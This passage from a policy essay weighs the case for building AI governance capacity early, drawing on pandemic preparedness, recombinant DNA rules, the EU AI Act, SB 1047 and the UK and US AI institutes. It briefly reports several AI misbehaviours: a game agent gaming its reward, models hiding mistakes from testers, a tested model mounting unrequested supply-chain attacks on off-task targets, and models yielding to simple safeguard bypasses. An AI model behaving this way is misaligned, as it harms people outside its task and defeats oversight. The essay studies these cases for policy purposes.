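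| Measure of deaths | Change in the death rate for each extra 10 per cent on the index |
|---|---|
| As reported | 3% higher (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Corrected for missing data | 7% lower (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Corrected for missing data and age | about 10% lower |

The uncertainty range for the last figure is roughly zero to 19.5 per cent. The benefit was larger early on, about 16 per cent after 100 days, which makes sense if preparation mostly helps a country react quickly.

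Timing changed the result in Europe too. In the larger countries of the European Union plus Britain, Goldschmidt found a correlation of 0.52 between preparedness scores and death rates early in the pandemic, none by the end of 2020, and −0.55 by July 2021, when better-prepared countries tended to have lower death rates. More recent work, such as *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026), uses excess mortality, the number of deaths above the level expected without a pandemic. This reduces the reporting problem because it does not depend on causes of death being recorded correctly.

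The corrected studies make it hard to argue that preparation was useless, and even harder to argue that it did harm. But they do not show that it saved many lives, because governments that score well on the index are probably well run in other ways too, and comparing countries cannot fully separate the effects of preparation from those of good government in general.

An average across countries also does little to explain the American record. The index could show that the United States had excellent laboratories and written plans, but not how well they would perform. In February 2020 the CDC's first test kits gave unreliable results in many state laboratories, and for weeks the country could barely track the virus. The index also could not show whether politicians would follow the plans or the public would trust them. Rankings of national AI policies have the same weakness.

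### The vaccine research that came first

American vaccine research performed much better than American testing. A coronavirus enters a cell using its spike protein, which changes shape as the virus fuses with the cell. A vaccine works best if it shows the immune system the earlier shape, but that shape is unstable. Scientists at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and several universities worked on this problem after MERS, a deadly disease caused by another coronavirus, appeared in 2012. In 2017 they reported that changing two of the building blocks of the MERS virus's spike protein kept it in the earlier shape.

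NIH scientists wanted to do the same kind of work on a prototype from each family of viruses that infects people, so that a vaccine for one virus could be the model for vaccines against its relatives. The American company Moderna contributed a fast way to make such vaccines using messenger RNA, a molecule that carries a cell's instructions for building a protein. Switching to a new virus mostly meant writing new instructions. NIH and Moderna were working together before Covid-19 appeared.

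| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 10 January 2020 | Scientists release the genetic sequence of the new virus |
| 13 January | NIH and Moderna settle the design of their vaccine |
| 16 March | The first volunteer receives a dose, 66 days after the release of the sequence |
| 27 July | A trial with about 30,000 volunteers begins |
| 18 December | American regulators authorise emergency use |

The early research may have improved the vaccine more than it sped up the first trial. The Chinese company Sinovac used the old method of killing the whole virus and began trials in April, only a month after Moderna. But its vaccine prevented about half of symptomatic cases in a large Brazilian trial, compared with 94 per cent for Moderna's in the United States. The trials followed different groups of people, so the comparison is rough, but a gap that wide suggests the years of preparation led to a better vaccine.

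Besides preparation, Covid-19 vaccines came quickly because the American government spent billions of dollars on trials and factories, and because the virus was spreading so widely that researchers could soon see who was protected. Without the government's money, a good vaccine design might have waited years for a large trial.

The government also avoided two of the mistakes of 1976. A 2005 law allowed it to protect vaccine makers from most lawsuits, so insurers could not hold up the programme. The government also paid companies to manufacture doses during the trials, but waited for the results before deciding whether to use them. Neustadt and Fineberg had recommended separating the decision to manufacture from the decision to vaccinate. This meant accepting some waste, since part of the money went to a vaccine that American regulators never authorised.

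### Judging preparation by a single outcome

In 2018 an auditor could reasonably have called the coronavirus research a waste. SARS, the first deadly coronavirus epidemic, had ended in 2003, MERS had caused few cases outside the Middle East, and Moderna had not brought a product to market. The research looks wise now because a related virus caused a pandemic in 2020.

Hindsight distorts judgements of the swine flu programme in the opposite way. Whether the chance of a pandemic in 1976 was 2 per cent or 20 per cent, the quiet winter that followed was the likely result. It is therefore almost no evidence of which estimate was better or whether preparing was a mistake. Telling the two estimates apart would take dozens of similar alarms. The lack of any trigger and the unsolved problem of liability are better evidence against the programme.

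Health officials in 1976 could study the flu pandemics of 1918, 1957 and 1968, and Neustadt and Fineberg still fault them for overconfidence in theories built on meagre evidence. Dozens of flu alarms may eventually accumulate, but an existential catastrophe can happen only once, and people who estimate the chance of one from AI have no earlier case to study. Nobody therefore knows how much time must pass without a catastrophe before a warning counts as wrong, which may make a false alarm harder to recognise.

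The success of the coronavirus vaccine is a limited precedent for AI in a similar way. NIH could prepare for an unknown virus because it had already studied related ones, and its preparation would have helped much less if the pandemic had come from a family that nobody had studied. Governments can likewise study mild versions of a feared AI behaviour, such as a model hiding a mistake from its testers. But nobody yet knows whether a model capable of escaping human control would resemble these milder cases as closely as the new virus resembled MERS.

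## Early rules for genetic engineering and for AI

Critics worried about lock-in say that a government acting early knows too little to choose a good design, and will then struggle to get rid of the bad one. Unlike the unused swine flu vaccine, which eventually expired, a law that nobody needs stays in force until a legislature repeals it.

### What the objection claims

Winter and Bullock favour building governance capacity early but accept much of this. They describe regulatory regimes as stickier and more path-dependent than people expect, meaning that early choices limit later ones. Once a law defines a "frontier model", companies design their compliance systems around the definition, courts interpret it and other legislatures copy it. Each step makes a different definition harder to adopt, even if everyone agrees it would be better.

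A rule also gives some groups a reason to oppose changing it. Companies that have paid to comply may want to keep a requirement that burdens new competitors. Auditors earn fees from it, and companies just outside its reach will fight attempts to extend it. Even without such opposition, a legislature has to find time to amend the law, and the law's supporters may fear that reopening it will let opponents weaken the parts that work.

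The objection succeeds only if the early design is likely to be wrong, if governments are slow to correct it, and if the harm it does in the meantime outweighs the benefit of acting early. The speed of correction makes a large difference in the earlier worked example, where a wrong design did 100 units of damage. Suppose instead that it does 25 units for each year it stays in force. If a government can remove it within a year, building early is worthwhile until the chance of a wrong design reaches about 94 per cent. If removal takes ten years, that threshold falls to 71 per cent. When the danger has only a 5 per cent chance of being real, the threshold is 23 per cent with removal in one year and 5 per cent with removal in ten. Lock-in should therefore worry people most if they think the danger is unlikely.

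### Governance misspecification

Legislators often cannot describe exactly what they want to prevent, so they regulate something easier to measure. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a useful proxy for safe driving, although speed doesn't perfectly track safety. Winter and Bullock's *The Governance Misspecification Problem* defines governance misspecification as a legal rule's reliance on a proxy that fails to serve the rule's purpose. They borrowed the idea from AI safety research. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained a system to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points instead of for winning. It learned to drive in circles, collecting points and crashing into other boats, and never finished the race.

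The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 is their clearest legal example. Record companies and equipment makers had argued for years over whether people could legally copy music at home. Congress allowed home copying but added a royalty to the price of digital recording equipment. It expected digital audio tape recorders to become common in American homes and wrote detailed rules for them. The Act applied to devices that could copy "digital musical recordings", which it defined to exclude anything stored on a computer hard drive.

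Few households bought the tape recorders. In the late 1990s people began copying music from their computers to portable players, and the record industry's trade association sued the maker of the Rio, an early player. A federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that the Act did not cover the Rio, because it copied music only from a hard drive. The judges recognised that their ruling would "effectively eviscerate the Act", since any manufacturer could avoid the royalty by passing music through a computer first.

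Congress had guessed wrong, and the mistake lasted. The Act is weaker evidence that early rules do harm, because the Rio stayed on sale and the main losers were the musicians and record companies who did not receive the royalties Congress had intended for them.

American export controls on supercomputers did more damage, even though officials could change them easily. The government wanted to keep powerful computers away from countries that might use them to design nuclear weapons. It defined supercomputers by their theoretical speed, and in 1991 it set the limit at 195 million operations per second. As ordinary computers improved, officials raised the limit six times between 1994 and 2000, finally to 85 billion. But by the late 1990s, anyone could link many cheap computers into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers. Changing the limit could not prevent this because it applied to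 single machines, yet the government kept using the same measure until 2006, at a cost to American manufacturers.

How long a mistake lasts also depends on whom it hurts. In 2011 Nevada passed the first American law on driverless cars, but defined them so broadly that the law covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance. It would have come close to banning most new models, so the legislature soon repealed and replaced it. Those hurt by an overly broad rule will demand a change, but a rule that covers too little probably lasts longer because the companies it leaves out will oppose extending it.

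Winter and Bullock recommend writing a law's purpose into its text, so that courts can interpret a proxy in light of that purpose. They also want regular reviews, though they concede that agencies often treat these as a formality. Their best example of quick updating is the Commerce Department's export controls on AI chips. The department restricted exports to China in October 2022, and Nvidia redesigned its chips to stay within the limits. A year later the department restricted the redesigned chips too, and waived the usual 30-day wait before a new rule takes effect.

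These cases show how misspecification happens but not how often, because Winter and Bullock selected failures and did not compare them in depth with rules for older technologies. Early rules for genetic engineering turned out better.

### Recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In the early 1970s, researchers in California learned to insert it into bacteria, which copy it as they multiply. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in rodents. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment.

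In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to pause two kinds of experiment. One was adding genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance to bacteria that did not naturally have them, and the other was inserting DNA from animal viruses. They also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee. NIH did so that October, before there were any rules for the committee to apply.

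About 140 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide how the work could resume. They agreed that most experiments could go ahead with safeguards matched to the estimated risk and that a few should wait. Their summary statement recommended strict protection at first, with changes as methods improved and scientists learned more about the risks. The NIH committee held its first meeting the day after the conference ended.

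NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice at P1 to sealed laboratories with airlocks at P4. For riskier experiments, scientists also had to use weakened bacteria. A strain qualified for the middle of three biological containment levels only if no more than one cell in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The guidelines banned six kinds of experiment, including the deliberate release of altered organisms.

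NIH began to relax these rules less than three years later.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| January 1979 | NIH lowers containment for many experiments and exempts some altogether |
| January 1980 | Most experiments in the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* move to the lowest level |
| 1982 | NIH replaces the outright bans with case-by-case review, and the committee rejects a proposal to make the guidelines voluntary |

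Evidence drove much of this. In 1977 specialists in infectious disease, few of whom had been at Asilomar, concluded that the laboratory strain could not cause an epidemic even with foreign DNA in it. NIH scientists then tested one of the original fears directly by putting the DNA of a virus that causes tumours in mice into bacteria and giving the bacteria to mice. They found the virus far less infectious in that form than on its own.

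NIH could act on such findings quickly because the guidelines were conditions on research grants. Its director could change them after consulting the committee and publishing a notice, without a vote in Congress. In 1977 members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA, including one by Senator Edward Kennedy to create a separate regulatory commission, but none passed. A commission could also have revised its own rules, but Congress would have created it in response to fears which scientists were already starting to abandon.

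The design of the guidelines also made them easier to loosen. Each kind of experiment had a containment level, so the committee could lower the level for one kind and leave the rest alone. The committee met regularly and was responsible for reviewing new evidence, and NIH paid for experiments that would produce it. Researchers had a strong interest in looser rules, and almost nobody made money from strict ones.

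The European Union, by contrast, put its rules on genetically modified organisms into legislation, beginning in 1990, with a definition that depends on the method used to alter an organism. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the law also covers crops made by newer gene-editing methods, even though some of the same changes could occur in nature. The Commission did not propose loosening the law for such crops until 2023. Many European voters distrust modified food, which explains part of the delay, so this is not a clean comparison of statutes and guidelines. But governments were still applying a definition from 1990 to a technique invented after it was written.

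The NIH committee outlasted the problem it was set up to solve. In the 1980s it turned to gene therapy, in which doctors alter a patient's cells, and it reviewed the first approved trial before treatment began in 1990. NIH's director proposed abolishing the committee in 1996. After meeting opposition, the director instead took away its power to approve trials, because the Food and Drug Administration already had that power. In 2019 NIH ended the committee's reviews of gene therapy, renamed it, and broadened its role to advising on emerging biotechnologies.

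Critics of Asilomar disagree about what went wrong. Kennedy complained in 1975 that the scientists had been making public policy in private. Historians such as Susan Wright, in *Molecular Politics* (1994), argue that the scientists reduced the issue to laboratory safety, which they could manage themselves. This left out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people, and helped researchers avoid outside regulation. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regret it because he thought the dangers were imaginary and the rules had delayed useful research.

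Watson's complaint depends heavily on hindsight. The pause and the strictest rules lasted only a few years, a small sacrifice for checking a danger that leading specialists had taken seriously. Wright's complaint is harder to dismiss. The people best able to judge the evidence also stood to gain from looser rules, and the record cannot show whether the committee would have tightened the guidelines as readily as it loosened them if the experiments had gone badly.

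### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal sorted AI systems by their intended use. It banned a few uses and placed heavy duties on high-risk ones, such as screening job applicants or deciding who can borrow money. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, later said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, adopted in 2020, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050" (quoted in Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025, *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*). She added that the Commission now expected this within a year.

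General-purpose models fitted the proposal badly because they have no single intended use. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) describes a wider problem. Policymakers had spent a decade designing rules for predictive AI, such as systems that score loan applications, and many features they relied on matter less for generative AI, which produces text or images. The paper finds that the two differ in how developers train them, what they produce and how companies supply them to one another.

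Because European lawmaking was slow, lawmakers had time to fix the AI Act before passing it. In December 2022 the member states agreed on a draft that would have left most details on general-purpose AI to a later decision by the Commission. The European Parliament added specific duties in June 2023, and the final deal that December included a separate set of rules for general-purpose models. The Act entered into force in August 2024. If lawmakers had finished two years earlier, the Act would have had a large gap, and they would have needed another law to fill it.

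The rules require every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training material. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers, and the total measures training compute.

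Compute is a proxy for dangerous ability. A developer can estimate it before training begins, and models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, so a fixed threshold misses a growing number of capable models. It also catches more weak models as compute gets cheaper. The Act partly allows for this by letting a provider argue that its model is not dangerous enough to belong in the group, and by letting the Commission add a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its abilities or its number of users.

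| The Commission can change | Only new legislation can change |
|---|---|
| The compute threshold, and the benchmarks and indicators that supplement it | The definition of a general-purpose model |
| The criteria for adding a model below the threshold | The duties that follow from systemic risk |
| The list of high-risk uses, within areas named in the Act | The areas themselves and the list of banned practices |
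| The details that technical documentation must contain | The maximum fines and the dates when duties begin |

The changes in the left-hand column do not require a new law, though Parliament or the member states can block most of them. The Commission is better placed than the officials who controlled supercomputer exports because it can look beyond the compute figure. It has less freedom over definitions, and the Act does not settle when a modified model counts as new. In July 2025 the Commission issued guidelines suggesting that a modified model counts as new if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The guidelines were a quick way to fill the gap, but courts do not have to follow them.

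The high-risk rules, which the Commission had designed first, ran into more trouble. They are broad, so companies need technical standards that define how accurate or well supervised a system must be. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the law. In 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards by April 2025. They missed the deadline, and the rules were due to take effect in August 2026 whether or not the standards existed.

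Lawmakers responded with the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). In November 2026 the Commission was still collecting comments on a draft form that some users of high-risk systems will have to complete, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

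The Omnibus offers evidence against both sides of the lock-in debate. The EU amended a major statute within two years of its entry into force, before the postponed duties had applied, so statutes are less rigid than the objection assumes. But lawmakers mainly changed the dates and kept the 2021 division of AI by intended use. The delay also shows that a government that writes rules before it has the capacity to apply them may have to postpone them. The original date might have been workable if the standards had been finished.

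The Omnibus also tightened the Act in one respect by banning, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Few companies would openly defend such systems, so the ban is weak evidence of how easily lawmakers could tighten rules on the main products of large AI companies.

On 2 August 2026, a year after the rules on general-purpose AI models began to apply, the European Commission gained the power to enforce them. It can evaluate models, restrict access to the European market and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But the unit that evaluates models has only 36 staff, as Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

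The European AI Office, which does this work for the Commission, sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. One set of requests covered safety, security and independent testing. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training material. In November Uuk reported that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, including how many had occurred and what the companies had changed since.

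Requests for information are the mildest of the Commission's powers. In an open letter, also in November, three European civil society groups urged EU leaders to be ready to use the stronger ones, up to and including fines and removal from the market. They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results. If the AI Office can't check how much compute a company used, its power to adjust the threshold is much less useful.

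### California's hundred-million-dollar threshold

California came close to adopting a threshold that would have been harder to correct. SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have required developers of very expensive models to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because it did not cover smaller models that might be just as dangerous.

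The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock argue that this threshold made sense in the summer of 2024 but was more or less obsolete by January 2025. That month the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a leading reasoning model. R1 was built on an earlier model, V3, whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million.

DeepSeek (2024) put the cost of V3's final training run at $5.576 million by multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip use by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The company says this leaves out earlier research and trial experiments, and the full cost of developing V3 was surely much higher, as sceptics often point out. But SB 1047 counted only the computing power used to train the model, at average cloud prices, and not the cost of the whole research programme. On the most natural reading, V3's cost under the bill would have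 been close to DeepSeek's figure.

The figure would also have to be far too low to change the result. At $2 an hour, V3 would have needed about 18 times the reported hours to reach $100 million. For R1 to reach that amount, the further training that turned V3 into R1 would have had to cost about $94 million, 17 times as much as V3. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that some people doubt DeepSeek's numbers. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) calculates from the model's size and training data that V3 should have taken about 2.5 million hours, close to the reported total. This shows only that DeepSeek's numbers are consistent with each other, since DeepSeek also supplied the size and data figures.

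V3 would also have fallen below SB 1047's compute threshold. The bill covered a new model only if its training cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* puts V3's training at 2.9 × 10^24 operations, about one thirty-fourth of that threshold. V3 is also below the European threshold, but the Commission could still add such a model to the systemic-risk group on other grounds, a power with no equivalent in California's bill.

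The bill would therefore not have covered DeepSeek's model, as Winter and Bullock say. But this may not have made the threshold obsolete, because the bill would not have covered comparable American models either. DeepSeek described V3 as about as good as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model Meta had released when the bill passed, took 30.84 million chip hours to train, or about $62 million at the hourly price DeepSeek assumed.

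SB 1047's threshold was evidently meant for the next generation of models, and some of those exceeded it. By outside estimates, xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, took more than 10^26 operations to train. The bill would have applied to the largest new models but missed cheaper ones that were catching up. The threshold was misspecified, but calling it "obsolete" is an overstatement.

The bill would also have been hard to update. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute threshold every year, but the training-cost threshold could change only with inflation. The law blog Inside Global Tech reads the bill the same way. Because a model had to meet both thresholds, the agency could never have extended the law to a new model that cost less than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock say that earlier versions of the bill had no cost threshold and that legislators probably added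 it to reassure start-ups. The interests that make a rule hard to change had already shaped this one before it passed. California's later law, SB 53, keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but drops the one for training cost. It places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

### Which parts become locked in

In these cases, lock-in is mainly a problem with fixed rules, especially definitions and measurements that only a legislature can change. The Audio Home Recording Act, Europe's definition of modified organisms and SB 1047's cost test all have this weakness. NIH, which had a standing committee and rules that its director could revise, corrected its mistakes faster than any of the legislatures except Nevada's.

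Institutions persist too, as the NIH committee did for decades after most of the original worry had gone. This did little damage because NIH could give the committee other work, though researchers lost time during the years when it reviewed gene therapy trials that another agency also had to approve. A government that sets up an AI testing office too early might do similar damage. It would do more if it gave the office a narrow mandate in a statute, because the office could not then easily move on to a new problem.

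An institution's early habits can also be hard to change. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research and campaign group, told Soares for *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026) that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years. If she is right, an AI Office that begins by sending polite letters may struggle to become stricter later, even though the law allows it.

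Neither the recombinant DNA guidelines nor the AI Act shows whether a flexible regulator can tighten rules against the wishes of a powerful industry. NIH loosened its guidelines because the experiments went well and researchers wanted more freedom, and the Omnibus gave companies more time. If evidence about AI is alarming, officials will have to tighten the rules, and the companies they regulate will have much more money than the biologists of the 1970s. NIH could also enforce its guidelines by withholding grants, a threat that means little to a company with private investors.

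It is also uncertain whether regulators can revise their rules quickly enough. NIH took two and a half years to make the first major revision to its genetic engineering rules, and the Commerce Department took a year to deal with Nvidia's redesigned chips. R1 appeared less than five months after California's legislature passed SB 1047. A regulator that revised its rules once a year would be quick by historical standards, but it could still spend much of its time enforcing a threshold that the newest models had made obsolete.

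## The British and American AI institutes in the events of 2026

A regulator can keep its rules up to date only if somebody finds out what the newest models can do. Britain and the United States each set up a body to find this out in 2023, when the best models still struggled with hacking exercises written for students. By 2026 the British body was testing models that could take over a simulated company network on their own. The record of these two institutes is the closest thing to a direct test of the case for building governance capacity early.

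### From founding to first results

In April 2023, about six weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the British government promised £100 million for a taskforce on the most capable AI models. In June it put Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, in charge, and he recruited researchers from AI companies and universities. That November, around the time of an international summit at Bletchley Park, Rishi Sunak's government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The same week, the American government announced an institute of the same name within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory.

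The British institute published its first test results in May 2024, about a year after the taskforce began. It had tested five unnamed leading models. Several answered chemistry and biology questions about as well as people with doctorates. Several could solve hacking exercises aimed at secondary-school students but struggled with those aimed at university students. All five gave harmful answers after simple attempts to get round their safeguards.

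The American institute took about as long. It had no access to unreleased models until August 2024, when it reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* calls the first of their kind. In November 2024, a year after its founding, it published its first large evaluation jointly with the British institute. The evaluation covered an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

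These dates add to the limited evidence on lead times. Winter and Bullock assume that building capacity takes years, but the British and American governments went from a decision to publishable tests in about one year. However, they hired people whom companies and universities had already trained, and the first tests were fairly simple. Legal authority has taken much longer, and three years after their founding, neither institute could require a company to hand over a model.

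Europe acquired the authority first. The European Commission created its AI Office in early 2024 and said the office would employ more than 140 people. The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when enforcement began. The Commission generally hires EU citizens on civil-service pay, which narrows an already small pool of candidates.

### Money and missions

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
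| Founded | November 2023, from a taskforce begun in April | November 2023 |
| First published evaluation | May 2024 | November 2024 |
| Funding in 2026 | About £66 million | $10 million, plus half of a $10 million loan |
| Later names | AI Security Institute (2025) | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2025); CAISSI (2026) |
| Department | Science and technology, then the Cabinet Office | Commerce |
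| Power to demand a model | None | None |

American presidents have repeatedly asked for more money than Congress provided. IAPS's *AI Highlights from the Biden Administrations FY2025 Budget Proposal* describes a $65 million request for the Commerce Department's AI work, which included setting up the institute. *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (Robusto, January 2025) called NIST "chronically underfunded" and urged Congress to grant the agency's request for another $47.7 million for AI. The institute received $10 million a year in fiscal years 2024 to 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A loan from a federal technology fund added $10 million over the last two of those years.

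That loan explains why published comparisons of the two budgets disagree. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) leaves the loan out and puts American funding at about one-eighth of British funding. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* counts half of it and says that the British institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. In October 2026 the British government promised its institute a further £120 million (The Straits Times, *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*), which is nearly two years' funding at the current rate.

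Both governments have also changed what their institutes are for. In February 2025, Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name and said that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. This narrowed the mission but left the main testing programme in place. The institute's official page now lists it as part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister.

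The American changes went further. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into CAISI, which the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* describes as "pro-innovation". Its current name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), reflects an executive order of September 2026. According to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), the order directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and for now the two terms have the same legal meaning.

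NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's present duties, which still include testing models for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. The centre must also serve as the industry's main contact in government and "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". These last two duties give it a reason to avoid embarrassing the companies it tests.

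Critics who fear that institutions drift from their purpose can fairly cite this case. It is also evidence against the worry about lock-in, because an institution with no statute behind it was very easy to redirect. A bill before Congress would write the centre's role into law. That would protect the centre from a hostile administration but make a bad design harder to correct, and the drafters would have to decide now which duties belong in the statute.

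### What the British tests found

The British institute tested Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the same month Anthropic announced it would limit the model's release because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. In the first of the institute's two kinds of test, a model has to recover hidden text from a computer system by exploiting a weakness in it. Mythos Preview solved 73 per cent of the expert-level versions, which no model could solve before April 2025.

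The second test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from initial reconnaissance to full control. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and it averaged 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The simulated network had no active defenders and there was no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result applies to small, poorly defended networks and does not show whether the model could take over a well-defended one.

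At the pace of 2023, a government that started building capacity in April 2026 would have published its first simple tests the following spring. The British institute had difficult tests ready when the ability appeared, some written before any model could pass them. This is good evidence for building early, but weaker evidence that doing so changed the outcome, because Anthropic had found the danger itself and decided to restrict the model. The tests gave ministers a way to check the company's alarming claim about its own product, which a sceptic could otherwise have taken for advertising.

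The institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026. It gave the model a task in a fully simulated environment and switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block dangerous cyber requests. In a supply-chain attack, an intruder reaches people by tampering with software they will install. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026) reports that the model completed such an attack on targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, although nobody had requested one. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent.

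The figure was measured with the filters off, so it is a poor guide to what ordinary customers would see. But it is relevant to the developer's own staff, who often run models without such filters. A rise of more than fourfold between two models from one company is also hard to dismiss. The results became public on 28 September, more than three weeks after the release began. OpenAI may well have had them sooner, but the first outside organisations to use Astra could not take them into account.

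Companies have been the most direct users of the British institute's findings. Transformer reports that the documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6, and Anthropic with Mythos and its successor Fable, list several vulnerabilities found by the institute and none found by CAISI. A company that learns of a flaw before release can fix it before criminals find it, which is probably the clearest benefit the institute has brought. The documents may understate CAISI's contribution, because some American tests take place in classified settings and a company might be unable to mention what they found.

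Inside the British government, the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, also advises the prime minister on AI. These channels matter because the institute cannot defend anything itself. On 22 October 2026, governments and companies took websites offline after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web. The British government was among them, and nobody had reported a successful attack, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. A government can learn from an evaluation that such a day is coming, but it needs other people who know which of its thousands of websites to take offline and how to repair them.

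### Reviews before release in Washington

CAISI has done a lot of testing for its budget. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the centre had completed over 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, and had just added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as partners. Developers often supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see capabilities the safeguards would otherwise hide. Specialists from other agencies also take part through the TRAINS Taskforce (NIST, 2026), so a small centre can draw on people who understand, for instance, nuclear or biological weapons.

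In June 2026, after the alarm over Mythos, President Trump signed an executive order that asked companies to submit their most powerful models for testing up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, but Trump dropped it because he feared it would slow American companies down. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) notes that the order rules out any mandatory licence. The National Security Agency, after consulting other officials, sets a classified threshold for which models qualify, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The White House settled the details in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that it had still not published them as of 10 September.

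In April the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*, and the head of NIST has stood in since. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments.

When the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models in June, the decision came out of a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. CAISI appears to have tested one of the models only days before, and Transformer concludes that its findings had little influence. People usually complain that testing bodies lack the power to act, but here officials acted and made little use of the test results. More testers would not have changed that, since the advisers were under no obligation to read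 the results.

The administration has tried to solve the problem by bringing the centre closer to the president. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House, and that a White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that by November the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office.

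There is a reasonable case for moving the centre closer to the president. Test results are more useful to a president whose staff can explain them, and the president's support may bring the centre a larger budget. Critics fear that the White House will soften findings that displease the industry. Outsiders could check for that if the centre published its assessments, so moving it closer to the president while keeping its work secret is worse than either change alone.

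### The case for 84 million dollars

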